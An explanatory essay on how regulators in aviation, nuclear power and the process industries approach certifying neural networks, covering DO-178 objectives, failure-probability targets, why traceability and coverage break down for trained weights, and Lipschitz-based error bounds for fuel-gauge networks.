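# Certifying neural networks in aviation, nuclear power and the process industries, and what it teaches about assuring general-purpose AI

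## What a safety regulator asks for, and what a neural network is

Certification is a regulator's formal finding that a product meets the safety rules for its use. An airliner must be certified before it carries passengers, and a nuclear reactor needs a licence on much the same principle. To get either, the applicant must supply an assurance argument, which is the reasoning and evidence that the system is safe enough for its job. Engineers have established methods for building these arguments for valves, wiring and ordinary computer programs. Those methods work poorly for neural networks, which are mathematical functions whose behaviour comes from training on data. Since the 1990s, engineers in aviation, nuclear power and the process industries (such as chemicals and oil refining) have looked for arguments that would work for neural networks, in jobs ranging from gauging fuel to steering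 a damaged aircraft.

### A function with learned numbers

The mathematics is short. A neuron takes several input numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed curve, typically S-shaped, as Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016), in *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, describe it. Neurons sit in layers: an input layer, one or more hidden layers, an output layer. In a feedforward network the numbers travel one way only, from input to output, and with a single hidden layer the whole thing is

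$$y = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

Here $x$ is the list of inputs (say, readings from the probes in a fuel tank) and $y$ is the output (kilograms of fuel). $W_1$ and $W_2$ are tables of weights, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are constant offsets, and $\sigma$ is the curve, which is applied to each hidden neuron separately. A network with three inputs, two hidden neurons and one output has eight weights and three offsets, and these eleven numbers determine its output for any input. Larger networks have more layers of the same kind.

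A training program sets those numbers. In supervised learning, the usual method for a job like gauging, the program runs through examples that pair an input with the right output, measures the network's error, and adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces it. This is attractive because nobody has to work out the physics of fuel sloshing in an oddly shaped tank, but Wilkinson and colleagues count the same fact as a weakness. The structure of the trained network bears little or no resemblance to the process it imitates, so an engineer cannot trace a weight back to a reason for it. The training data must also contain the intended behaviour in full, because it is not specified anywhere else.

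It matters a great deal to a regulator whether a network's weights can change after training. In a fixed network, engineers freeze the weights before the product enters service, so the network does the same arithmetic every time and the same $x$ always gives the same $y$ on every aircraft. An adaptive network keeps changing its weights while it operates, using feedback on its performance. This lets it respond to conditions nobody planned for, such as a damaged wing, but the same $x$ can give a different $y$ a week later, and nobody can predict the network's performance without knowing what it has learned since.

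The literature blurs this distinction. Wilkinson and colleagues apply "adaptive" even to systems that learn only during design and are then frozen. EUROCAE, which writes equipment standards for European aviation, has a working group on AI, *WG-114*, whose scope statement attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems in general. That is wrong for a fixed network, apart from quirks of parallel hardware. Wilkinson and colleagues tried to define "deterministic", found it more complicated than it looked and stopped using it.

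Many flight computers use gain scheduling, which looks adaptive but isn't. Engineers work out controller settings in advance for a grid of speeds, altitudes and aircraft configurations, and the computer picks the stored set that matches the current conditions. *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (Jacklin, 2008) treats this as partial adaptation at most. At any one flight condition the controller is a classical one, which engineers can test in simulation and in flight before anyone relies on it.

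### How aviation grades failure

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies them in the EU. Their rules for assessing failures in large passenger aircraft are closely aligned. Under both, the applicant first lists the failure conditions, which are the ways that losing a function or having it work incorrectly could affect the aircraft and the people on it, and grades each by severity. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) contains the current severity scale. The last column of the table gives the matching design assurance level in DO-178, the standard for assuring airborne software.

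| Failure condition | Typical effect | Allowed probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | On the order of $10^{-9}$ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; crew too stretched to rely on; a few serious or fatal injuries | On the order of $10^{-7}$ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of margin or rise in workload; possibly injuries | On the order of $10^{-5}$ or less | C |
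| Minor | Slight loss of margin, some discomfort | On the order of $10^{-3}$ or less (no calculation required) | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | E |

The figure of one in a billion has a fairly homely origin, which the FAA recounts in an appendix. In the 1960s the British authority, working on Concorde, took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of them came from the aircraft's systems. That left a budget of $10^{-7}$ per hour for all system failures together. Checking the total across every hazard proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

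$$10^{-6} \times \tfrac{1}{10} \div 100 = 10^{-9}$$

Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, gives a second derivation. A hundred aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about $10^7$ hours, and with a hundred catastrophic conditions at $10^{-9}$ each, none should occur in the life of the fleet. Production runs now go into the thousands, as Rushby observes, and the calculation no longer gives that result. Five thousand aircraft on the same schedule would fly about 500 million hours and have some fifty catastrophes if every condition were right at its limit. Real designs evidently do much better than the limit, and the FAA says explicitly that the numbers are aids to judgement, not accident-rate goals. The FAA also requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophe, whatever the calculated probability.

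Hardware can meet a target like this through redundancy. If a computer breaks down once in 100,000 hours, and nothing can break two of them at once, the chance of losing both in the same hour is about $10^{-5} \times 10^{-5} = 10^{-10}$. A programming mistake, however, is present from delivery and causes a failure whenever the triggering input occurs. Two copies of one program will fail together on that input, and so will two copies of one trained network. The FAA counts failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent, so adding an identical copy doesn't help meet the target.

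The industry has no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for design errors in a program, according to *Introduction to DO-178C*, a guide from Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools. The FAA still accepts exhaustive testing for simple systems. Complex systems have too many possible states to test or even list, and Rushby calculates in *Aircraft Software Certification* that directly measuring a failure rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour would take 114,000 years. For these systems, the FAA instead accepts development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and code. The more severe the consequences of a failure could be, the more work is required.

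The severity grade determines the software's level, and the level determines the objectives it must meet for reviews, tests, documents and the like. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* lists 71 objectives for Level A software, 33 of them with independence (someone other than the developer does the checking), 26 for Level D and none for Level E. The rate of less than once in a billion hours in the table above applies to the failure condition, not to Level A software. DO-178 contains no failure rate for software, and doing more reviews does not establish one.

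The targets are about how often things fail, but the objectives are all about whether the code is correct, and the higher levels have more of them. Rushby calls this a conundrum, because it isn't obvious why more evidence of correctness should mean fewer failures. The answer he favours, which goes back to Littlewood and others, is to ask how likely it is that the program is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. The chance of failure is then the chance that the program is imperfect times the chance that an imperfect program fails. Extra objectives lower the first factor. This makes sense of the practice, although the probability of perfection has to be judged rather than measured.

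A program is "perfect" in this sense if it meets the requirements it should have had, which may differ from the ones it was given. Rushby wrote in 2011 that no crash in passenger service had been attributed to software error. He credited this partly to factors outside the standard, such as thorough accident investigation and a small group of experienced suppliers building aircraft much like the previous generation. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, flight-control software designed to act on a single sensor's readings pushed the nose down when that sensor was faulty.

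### Nuclear plants and process plants

Nuclear regulators rely less on a scale of probabilities for each function and more on separating a plant's safety systems from the equipment that runs it day to day. The safety systems shut the reactor down, cool the core and contain radioactivity when something has gone wrong. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires these systems to have redundant channels and to be independent of all other equipment physically, electrically and in data communication, so that a fault in ordinary equipment cannot stop them from acting. International standards use a finer grading, with categories A, B and C according to a function's importance to safety. Under both approaches, the strictest demands on software apply to the safety systems. A network that plots trends for maintenance engineers therefore faces far lighter demands than one that can affect whether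 the reactor shuts down.

The process industries do put a number on safety functions. Their standards, IEC 61508 and its process-sector offshoot IEC 61511, define four safety integrity levels (SILs) by how much a function cuts risk. For a function that acts on demand, such as a trip that closes a valve when pressure climbs too high, SIL 1 means that it fails between one time in ten and one time in a hundred. Each further level is ten times stricter, up to SIL 4, at between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. Engineers work out the level they need by counting independent protection layers. Suppose the ordinary control system lets a reactor vessel overheat once in ten years, and a relief valve fails to cope one time in a hundred, so the vessel would rupture once in a thousand years. If the company will tolerate one rupture in 500,000 years, the trip must cut the risk by a further factor of 500,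 which requires SIL 2. Multiplying these figures is valid only if the layers share no common cause of failure, so the trip normally has its own sensor, logic and valve. IEC 61511 also caps the credit for ordinary control at a factor of ten, however good the controller. A SIL also sets requirements for how engineers develop the software, for much the same reason as in aviation.

### Who decides, and what they decide on

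In aviation, the FAA and EASA certify aircraft and engines, and authorise some items of equipment. They approve software only as part of one of these products, because its hazards depend on what it is connected to. At the start of a project, the authority settles the certification basis, which is the set of applicable rules plus any special conditions for unusual features. The applicant then proposes a means of compliance, the plan for showing that the design meets those rules. In the United States, designated engineering representatives, whom the FAA approves and the manufacturer employs, do much of the checking. Jacklin points out that these representatives and the FAA judge whether software plans and test evidence are adequate. DO-178B, the 1992 version of the aviation software guidance, didn't define what counted as adequate, and for adaptive controllers there was no earlier approval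 to compare with.

Private bodies write the standards (RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe for DO-178), and a regulator may then accept them. This endorses a method, which is a smaller step than approving a product. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) recognises DO-178 as one acceptable means of compliance. An applicant may propose another, but it has to give an equivalent level of safety, and EASA approves it product by product. In principle, an applicant could therefore make a new kind of argument about a neural network. In practice, according to Jacklin, people in the industry treated DO-178B as a requirement because nobody had defined the alternatives.

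Research is further still from approval, even when the regulator pays for it. The 2016 report by Wilkinson and colleagues has the FAA's name on the cover but includes a notice that it is not FAA policy. A NASA research flight is evidence that a controller worked on that aircraft under those test conditions, but NASA cannot certify anything for airline use.

Nuclear power and the process industries divide the work differently. The NRC licenses nuclear plants. It can also review a vendor's method once, in what it calls a topical report, but each plant that wants to use the method must still show that it meets the attached conditions. In Britain, the plant's operator writes a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation assesses it. For chemical plants, the main authorities are the Occupational Safety and Health Administration in the United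 States and the Health and Safety Executive in Britain. Neither certifies controllers. The plant's owner is responsible for running it safely, and private assessment firms issue the SIL certificates that come with many components.

### The main dates

- 1992: RTCA issues DO-178B on 1 December, the date in the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014).
- 1994: The FAA publishes a handbook chapter on artificial intelligence in aircraft. Its main subject is expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists.
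- 2008: Jacklin reports that the FAA has certified no adaptive flight control system.
- 2011: RTCA issues DO-178C on 13 December.
- 2016: Wilkinson and colleagues find that civil aviation still makes no use of adaptive systems.
- 2019: EUROCAE and its American counterpart SAE International set up a joint committee on AI. Its statement of concerns about existing standards follows in April 2021, according to SAE International and EUROCAE (2025).
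- 2020: An industry project with FAA members concludes that the first machine learning in commercial aviation will be limited to systems that stop learning before they enter service, as Redman, Ward and Carrico (2020), in *AFE 87*, report.
- 2023 and 2024: EASA publishes the second version of its AI roadmap in May 2023 and a fuller concept paper in March 2024, on the chronology in EASA (2026).
- August 2025: The joint committee's draft standard for machine learning goes out for comment with EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). The target for publication, at that point June 2026, later moves to 31 December 2026.
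- November 2025: EASA proposes its first rules on AI in aviation.
- 2026: Comments on the proposal close in March, and EASA issues a further draft of its concept paper on 3 June. In September the proposal is still awaiting EASA's responses to the comments, with a second one, for individual areas of aviation, to follow, according to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

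## Why the ordinary software argument does not cover a trained network

### From requirement to code to test

An argument under DO-178 begins with system requirements, which the software team receives from the engineers responsible for the whole aircraft system. Suppose one requirement is to warn the crew when a wing tank runs low. The software team turns this into high-level requirements, which define what the program must do, such as switch on a warning light within two seconds of the measured fuel falling below 500 kilograms. The team then writes low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write code without deciding anything further. In this example, the program must average the last eight readings and switch on the light if the average is below 500 kilograms. The programmer writes source code from these requirements, and a compiler turns it into the object code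 that runs on the aircraft.

Engineers must be able to trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, and each piece of code back to a requirement, because code without one does something nobody asked for. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) sums up the aim as software that implements its requirements "and nothing else". Programmers sometimes have to add requirements of their own, such as how to round a number. They must send these back to the safety engineers, who check that they don't invalidate the safety analysis.

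Testers write their tests from the requirements, for example with 499 kilograms, 501 kilograms and a dead probe. While the tests run, a tool records which parts of the code they exercise, known as structural coverage. At Level C the tests must execute every statement. At Level B they must also take every decision both ways, and at Level A they must also show that each condition in a decision can independently change the decision's outcome (modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC). Level D has no coverage target for code. The benefit comes from investigating the gaps. If every test passes but forty lines never ran, the team has to find out whether it forgot a test, forgot a requirement or wrote code that should not be there.

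### A weight has no requirement behind it

The two ends of this chain work fairly well for a trained network, since engineers can write system requirements for it and the code is a few lines of multiplication and addition. The problem is in the middle, with the trained parameters, which nobody can interpret by reading them. Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023) point out in *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* that these parameters matter at least as much as the code that processes them. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) consider it practically impossible to map individual weights to the functions they perform, and conclude that a network cannot meet DO-178C's traceability objectives. The one option Wilkinson and colleagues leave is to show that the network's behaviour matches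 its specification, and inspecting the weights will often not be enough to show this.

A network's size is one problem, and another is that many different sets of weights compute the same function. In a network with one hidden layer that uses the S-shaped function $\tanh$, an engineer can swap two hidden neurons along with all their weights without changing the output for any input. Reversing the signs of a neuron's incoming weights and bias and of its outgoing weights also leaves the output unchanged, because $\tanh(-s) = -\tanh(s)$. A network with ten hidden neurons therefore has $10! \times 2^{10}$, or about 3.7 billion, equivalent arrangements of its weights. To trace a weight of 0.83 to a requirement, an engineer would also have to explain why it isn't −0.83 or in a different row, and the only reason is the random numbers from which training started.

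The lines of code do have requirements, but trivial ones. A reviewer can trace a matrix multiplication to a requirement to multiply the matrices and learn nothing about the fuel tank. This is presumably why Collins Aerospace (2023) calls the traceability objectives irrelevant to a network, a stronger criticism than calling them unmet.

DO-178C has a provision for behaviour that comes from data, such as a configuration table. The team may keep the data in a separate file if it verifies all the behaviour that results from the file's contents. This is reasonable for twenty settings, but Dmitriev and colleagues think it is impossible for a large network, so they rule the provision out.

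### Full coverage from one test

A made-up gauge shows what goes wrong with coverage. It takes a probe reading $x$ between 0 and 1 and returns the fraction of the tank that is full. Suppose the correct answer is $\tanh(x)$, and that training has produced this network with three hidden neurons:

$$y = \tanh(x) + \tfrac{1}{4}\tanh(100x - 73) - \tfrac{1}{4}\tanh(100x - 77)$$

In code, with the input weights in `v`, the offsets in `b` and the output weights in `w`, the two matrix products come down to one loop:

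```
y = 0
for i = 1 to 3:
    y = y + w[i] * tanh(v[i] * x + b[i])
return y
```

When run once with $x = 0.5$, the program returns the correct answer, 0.462. This run executes every statement. The only decision is whether to repeat the loop, and its condition is true three times and then false, so the test takes both branches. Because the decision has a single condition, the test also achieves MC/DC. This one passing test meets the coverage target for Level A, leaving aside the inside of the `tanh` routine, which would come from a maths library with its own tests.

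At $x = 0.75$ the correct answer is 0.635, but the program returns 1.117, which is more than a full tank. The second and third neurons cancel almost everywhere, but between about 0.73 and 0.77 they add up to a spike of nearly half a tank. Eleven tests at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 would miss the spike too, because the largest error among them is about 0.001.

If a programmer had written the same fault by hand, it would look something like `if x > 0.73 and x < 0.77: y = y + 0.48`. The test at 0.5 would not have executed the addition, so coverage would have been below 100% and someone would have had to ask what the line was for. In the network, the spike comes from the values of the parameters, so there is no unexecuted line to find.

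Many newer networks replace the smooth curve with a function that returns its input if positive and zero otherwise, which a programmer may well code with an `if`. A typical input still covers both branches, because it leaves some neurons on and others off. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one randomly picked input reached 100% code coverage.

Researchers have proposed measuring which neurons the tests activate, instead of which lines of code they execute. In the example, tests at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ drive both of the neurons that cause the spike from one end of their range to the other, and both tests pass. Requiring every pair of neurons to show all four combinations of high and low would expose the spike. But a thousand neurons have about two million such combinations, and the tests could still miss a fault that depends on three neurons together. Neuron measures may well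 be useful for finding bugs. Certification would also require establishing how much of which measure is enough for each software level, which *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, by Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, lists as work still to do.

### The gap studies, 1994 to 2021

The FAA's 1994 handbook chapter on AI largely predates the problem. *Artificial intelligence and expert systems for avionics* (Harrison, Saunders and Saraceni, 1993), an earlier conference paper that shares two writers with the chapter and covers similar material, surveys the technology, its uses in aircraft and the certification issues. The expert systems of the time automated procedures that people already knew, and engineers intended these systems as advisers. People write the rules of such a system one by one, so a reviewer can at least read a rule and ask where it came from.

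By 2008 the subject had become controllers that learn in flight. Jacklin sorted the guidance in DO-178B into 25 topics and marked six as harder for adaptive software: performance requirements, software requirements, the verification plan, the test cases, the certification plan and life-cycle data. Most of the difficulty is in showing that the controller learns the right thing, and quickly enough, in conditions that nobody has listed in advance. Life-cycle data is on the list partly because of how researchers work. Under DO-178B, a team is supposed to define its tests before writing any code, but researchers tend to try one fix after another in simulation until something works, and they lose the record of what failed.

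Jacklin's table marks traceability as no harder than usual, which is surprising given the points above. This is possibly because the learning algorithm is ordinary code with ordinary requirements, so its documents can look complete even when nobody has explained the weights it will produce.

In a 2016 study for the FAA, Wilkinson and colleagues count traceability among the hard objectives. NASA's Langley Research Center surveyed the field in the first phase. In the second, Honeywell took one example, a flight controller that switches to newly learned settings when a pilot's command or a detected failure triggers it, and compared it with DO-178's development and verification objectives. For each group of objectives, the appendix gives the purpose, the difficulty and some possible remedies. It finds that a few objectives, such as producing the object code, are no harder than before. Testing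 is harder because a tester has to know the right answer before running a test, and here the right answer depends on what the controller has learned, which the tester cannot observe. The worst-case running time also becomes difficult to establish.

Wilkinson and colleagues found that complete structural coverage of the code would give too little information about the range of states the controller could reach through learning. They wanted two techniques that did not exist: one to sort the learned states into a manageable number of classes, so that a single test could stand for a whole class, and one to measure how many of those states the tests had covered. They describe their analysis as incomplete because they ran out of resources before settling whether some objectives posed special difficulties.

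Rockwell Collins, an avionics maker, and the research firm SIFT carried out a wider survey for NASA, covering AI algorithms as well as adaptive control. *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, 2015) traces the difficulty of certifying these systems to a principle behind civil certification, that engineers must completely specify and verify correct behaviour before operation. That principle is hard to satisfy for a controller designed to cope with unforeseen damage.

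The statement of concerns from the joint SAE and EUROCAE committee followed in spring 2021, under the numbers AIR6988 and ER-022. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) compares typical machine-learning development with the standards for software, hardware and whole systems. In EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (2021), the committee describes the document as an analysis of how and why existing standards cannot be reliably used. *AI for Future Skies* (Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai, 2021) reports that the committee wanted the industry to agree on the problem before it drafted a solution. Dmitriev and colleagues say the statement lacks detail on specific objectives, and they supplied some of that detail for fixed networks.

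By then, data had become a separate concern. AVSI, the industry research consortium that ran the AFE 87 project, listed open questions that included how to determine whether a training set is correct and complete, and how much retraining a network needs after a sensor change.

### Why the gap stayed open

The gap differed slightly from study to study. Jacklin and Honeywell studied controllers that learn in flight, and Honeywell left out networks that engineers train beforehand and then freeze. The NASA half of that study does discuss a frozen network, for fuel gauging, and concludes that operating it raises much the same concerns as operating a conventional design, once engineers have thoroughly reviewed its nonlinear behaviour. So the studies from 2008 to 2016 mostly described a harder problem than the one industry took up around 2020, and they were less help with it than one might expect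 from so many studies.

There was also no precedent for certification. Jacklin observes that research programmes restrict the flight conditions and hardware to demonstrate a concept quickly, and leave the certifiable version to future developers. There could be no precedent until one of those developers had a system certified. Ten years later, *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Nguyen of NASA, still included the heading "Certification Gaps".

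Standards committees work from experience, which this field lacked. Rushby (2009), in *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems*, argues that certifying against standards works well in conservative fields, because each standard can include lessons from earlier systems, and probably less well where innovation moves faster than experience accumulates. DO-178C came nineteen years after DO-178B, and EUROCAE still lists the joint committee's standard for machine learning as a draft.

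A gap study can show that engineers need a new measure of test coverage, but it can't supply one. Honeywell asked for such a measure in work it finished in 2013, and Dmitriev and colleagues were still evaluating candidates in their runway-sign study.

### Can a network meet DO-178 as it stands?

Some developers saw no gap, arguing that adaptive software can satisfy every guideline in DO-178B by the usual methods. Jacklin reports this argument, citing a 2005 conference talk by Santhanam. He agrees that a team could produce all the documents, but does not accept that anyone could tell whether they were adequate.

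Dmitriev and colleagues test a version of this view on a fixed network. They treat training as part of system design, so the software team receives a finished network and uses it as the low-level requirements. The code then only has to carry out the network's arithmetic. This has a precedent in DO-331, the supplement to DO-178C on model-based development, in which engineers write code directly from a mathematical model. At Level D, this approach also removes the difficulty, because that level has no objectives for low-level requirements.

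Their trial system finds airport signs in images from a camera on a taxiing aircraft, so that it can read them out to the pilot. They trained and tested it on 500 images from a flight simulator and about 50 frames from online videos. It had to find at least 95% of the signs, a figure they call arbitrary, and it found over 99% in the combined test set. They went through the eleven development and verification objectives for Level D, leaving out a few that are the same for a network as for ordinary software, and concluded that a project could meet them all.

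The conclusion seems right, but the evidence for it is thin. What they call precision is the share of real signs that the network found, so false alarms don't lower it, and images without signs appear only in a separate robustness test. They also looked at the failures on the simulated test images, corrected the data and retrained, so the images meant to check the network had also helped to shape it. None of this prevents the network from meeting Level D. It passes because Level D has no objectives for the links that a network breaks, which is acceptable only because a failure at that level would have minor consequences.

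If the same network also braked the aircraft automatically at a "do not enter" sign, it would probably be Level C, and the team would have to verify the low-level requirements, meaning the weights, and show that its tests cover them. DO-331 helps somewhat, because running the network on test data can count towards many of these objectives, but Dmitriev and colleagues accept that it doesn't solve traceability and coverage. For Level C, they suggest, among other options, installing dissimilar redundant networks so that each needs only Level D. That may be sensible engineering, but it doesn't show how a single network could meet the Level C objectives for traceability and coverage.

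Honeywell's engineers made a better case for the counter-view. Wilkinson, Lynch and Bharadwaj (2013) published their half of the FAA study as *Regulatory Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, nearly three years before the FAA did. They think the main problem is writing correct and complete high-level requirements, along with constraints on the system. For their controller, these would include a permitted range for every learned setting, proven stability, and a fallback if the controller leaves its range. They consider DO-178B inadequate, but they think the regulations need no major change with DO-178C and its supplements, which give more credit for mathematical analysis, although some of the necessary analysis tools did not yet exist.

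This works only if somebody can write the requirement. For the made-up gauge, it takes one line: for every $x$ from 0 to 1, $y$ must be within 0.01 of $\tanh(x)$. That rules out the spike without referring to individual weights. Nobody can write an equivalent line for the sign reader, because no formula picks out the images that contain a sign. Its developers had to count the training images as part of the requirements, so the requirements omit any situation missing from those images. Even the gauge's engineers still have to verify their requirement for every reading between 0 and 1, and no finite set of tests can do that without some limit on how far the network's output can move between test points.

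## Bounding a fixed network's error against a trusted function

A fixed network's weights limit how far its output can move between two test points, and engineers can calculate that limit. In 1999 Radoslaw Zakrzewski filed a patent that bases an assurance argument on this limit. He was an engineer at Simmonds Precision, a Goodrich company that makes aircraft fuel gauges. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018) counts his work among the first attempts to verify networks rigorously.

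### A network in place of a table

No sensor directly measures the mass of fuel in a wing, so the gauge has to infer it from pressures or fuel heights at a few points in a tank that bends, tilts and is full of internal structure. Conventionally, engineers run a detailed computer model of the tank for a grid of conditions and store the results in a look-up table, and the software on the aircraft interpolates between them. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, the drawbacks are that the table needs a lot of memory and treats each sensor as a separate dimension even though the readings are related. A table with five inputs and 21 grid values for each has about 4.08 million entries, whereas a neural network with five inputs and 20 hidden neurons has 141 weights and offsets.

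In *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*, Zakrzewski blames the poor reputation of neural networks on a confusion between training, which can be unpredictable, and running the trained network, which is not. Once its weights are frozen, a network computes a function from stored numbers, as a lookup table does. The one difference he thinks matters for certification is that an engineer can read the limits of a table's output off its entries, because interpolation stays within the range of the surrounding values, but can't read a network's limits off its weights. If a calculation bounds the network's output and shows that the network stays close to an already certifiable table, the network should be certifiable too.

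The analogy is imperfect because a checker can recompute any table entry from the shape of the tank but has no such check for a weight. Individual weights don't need to be checked, though, because the argument covers the network's behaviour over the whole input range. This is close to what DO-178C requires for data kept in a separate file, and it is feasible for a small network.

### Cells, corners and slopes

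The limit on movement is a Lipschitz constant, a number $K$ such that for any two inputs $u$ and $v$

$$|f(u) - f(v)| \le K\,\|u - v\|$$

For a network with one hidden layer, one input and the function $\tanh$, whose slope is never more than 1, a valid $K$ is the sum over the hidden neurons of input weight times output weight, ignoring signs. The made-up fuel gauge with the spike has $K = 1 + 25 + 25 = 51$. Suppose that its engineers retrain it and get

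$$f(x) = 1.005\,\tanh(0.995x)$$

which has $K \approx 1$. The correct answer is still $\tanh(x)$, which also has $K = 1$, and the error still has to stay within 0.01 for every $x$ from 0 to 1.

The engineers divide the range into cells of width $h$ and calculate the error $e(x) = f(x) - \tanh(x)$ at both ends of each cell. The error can change no faster than the two constants added together, here 2. At a point $x$ between the ends $a$ and $b$ it is therefore at most $e(a) + 2(x-a)$, and also at most $e(b) + 2(b-x)$. Averaging the two gives

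$$e(x) \le \frac{e(a)+e(b)}{2} + h$$

and the same reasoning gives a lower limit. The worst cell sets the result for the whole range.

For the retrained gauge, the worst cell is the last one, where the error at the ends is about 0.0017. Ten cells give a bound of about 0.10, which is too loose to be useful. A hundred cells give 0.0117, which narrowly misses the requirement, and 125 cells give 0.0097, which meets it. Testing the 126 endpoints of those cells therefore proves the requirement for every reading between 0 and 1, including the untested ones.

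The gauge with the spike passed eleven ordinary tests. For this gauge, the two constants add up to 52, so ten cells leave a margin of $52 \times 0.05 = 2.6$ full tanks, which is too wide to prove anything useful. Reducing the margin to 0.01 would take 2,600 cells, and about a hundred of the test points would then fall on the spike. A bad network cannot pass this check by luck, because steeper weights increase the number of tests required.

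Zakrzewski (2001) uses this combination of grid and growth rates in *Verification of a trained neural network accuracy*. The patent gives a tighter version that also uses the error's slope at each corner and a limit on how fast that slope can change. The allowance for the unknown error inside each cell then shrinks mostly with the square of the cell width. On the retrained gauge, ten cells are enough to prove a bound of about 0.0055.

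Hull, Ward and Zakrzewski (2002), in *Verification and validation of neural networks for safety-critical applications*, extended the technique to networks built from polynomials instead of S-shaped curves. The paper covers flight control as well as gauging, again with networks that replace look-up tables. Hull and Ward worked at Barron Associates, a research firm that also took part in the fuel-gauge work.

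### The cost of more inputs

With two inputs the cells are rectangles with four corners, and with $n$ inputs they have $2^n$ corners. The same reasoning applies, but the number of test points grows exponentially with $n$. Zakrzewski (2004), in *Method and apparatus for randomized verification of neural nets*, calculates the testing time for 20 intervals per input on a computer that makes 20 million evaluations a second.

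| Inputs | Test points | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.08 million | A fifth of a second |
| 10 | $1.67 \times 10^{13}$ | Just under 10 days |
| 20 | $2.78 \times 10^{26}$ | Over 400 billion years |

The real position is somewhat worse, because 20 intervals is coarse and the cells get bigger. In one dimension, a point is on average half a cell width from the corners. In ten dimensions, that average can reach about 2.2 cell widths, so the same $K$ leaves a much larger margin and the grid has to be even finer.

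Fuel gauging is a small enough problem to check with a grid of points. Zakrzewski describes the state of a tank with five numbers: two angles of tilt, the height of the fuel surface, the fuel temperature and the strength of the acceleration. His checks typically used between one million and ten million points. A camera image has at least thousands of inputs, which is too many for a grid to cover.

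### Noisy sensors

A gauge in service receives sensor readings, not the state of the tank. These readings are noisy and correlated, so most combinations of them never occur and a grid over them would be largely wasted. There is also no table of right answers for a given set of noisy readings. Zakrzewski (2002), in *Verification of performance of a neural network estimator*, avoids both problems by laying the grid over the states instead.

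Let $x$ be the state, $\psi(x)$ the readings that perfect sensors would give, $\zeta$ the noise and $\varphi(x)$ the true fuel mass. The computer model of the tank supplies both $\psi$ and $\varphi$. The error then splits into two parts:

$$f(\psi(x)+\zeta) - \varphi(x) = \big[f(\psi(x)) - \varphi(x)\big] + \big[f(\psi(x)+\zeta) - f(\psi(x))\big]$$

The first bracket contains no noise, so the cell method works as before, with the sensor model and the network treated as a single function. The second bracket is at most $K_f$, the network's own Lipschitz constant, times the maximum size of the noise.

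Finer cells don't reduce the second part. If the made-up gauge's probe can be wrong by 0.02, the bound rises by 0.02, and more computing can't bring it under 0.01. With one probe that is correct, because the gauge really can be that far out. With many sensors the bound is pessimistic, because it assumes that every sensor is at its worst at the same moment, in the most harmful combination. Much of the reason for having nine sensors is that their errors partly cancel.

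### Random test points

For problems with too many inputs, Zakrzewski's 2004 patent application gives up certainty and draws the test points at random. Suppose that a randomly drawn point has probability $p$ of giving an error beyond the limit. The chance that $M$ independent tests all pass is $(1-p)^M$. An engineer chooses a failure probability $\varepsilon$ that would be tolerable and a small chance $\delta$ of being misled, and requires $(1-\varepsilon)^M \le \delta$, which gives

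$$M \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

If the tolerated failure rate and the chance of wrongly accepting a network that exceeds it are both set at one in a million, the network must pass 13.8 million tests without a failure, however many inputs it has. The Chernoff bound, a general formula for estimating probabilities, would require 6.9 trillion tests. Fewer are needed here because the network is accepted only if it passes every test.

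This result is much weaker than a bound. All 13.8 million tests would miss a spike covering one ten-millionth of the range about a quarter of the time. Zakrzewski compares $\varepsilon$ with aviation's figure of $10^{-9}$, but $\varepsilon$ is a probability per random test, and the aviation figure is per flight hour. A gauge that takes a reading every second takes 3,600 an hour, so at $10^{-9}$ per reading we would expect $3.6 \times 10^{-6}$ bad readings per hour. He also suggests that after a failed run the engineer may widen the error limits to include the largest error seen. That is legitimate only if the engineer tests again with a fresh set of random points and has a reason, independent of the network, to think the wider limits are safe.

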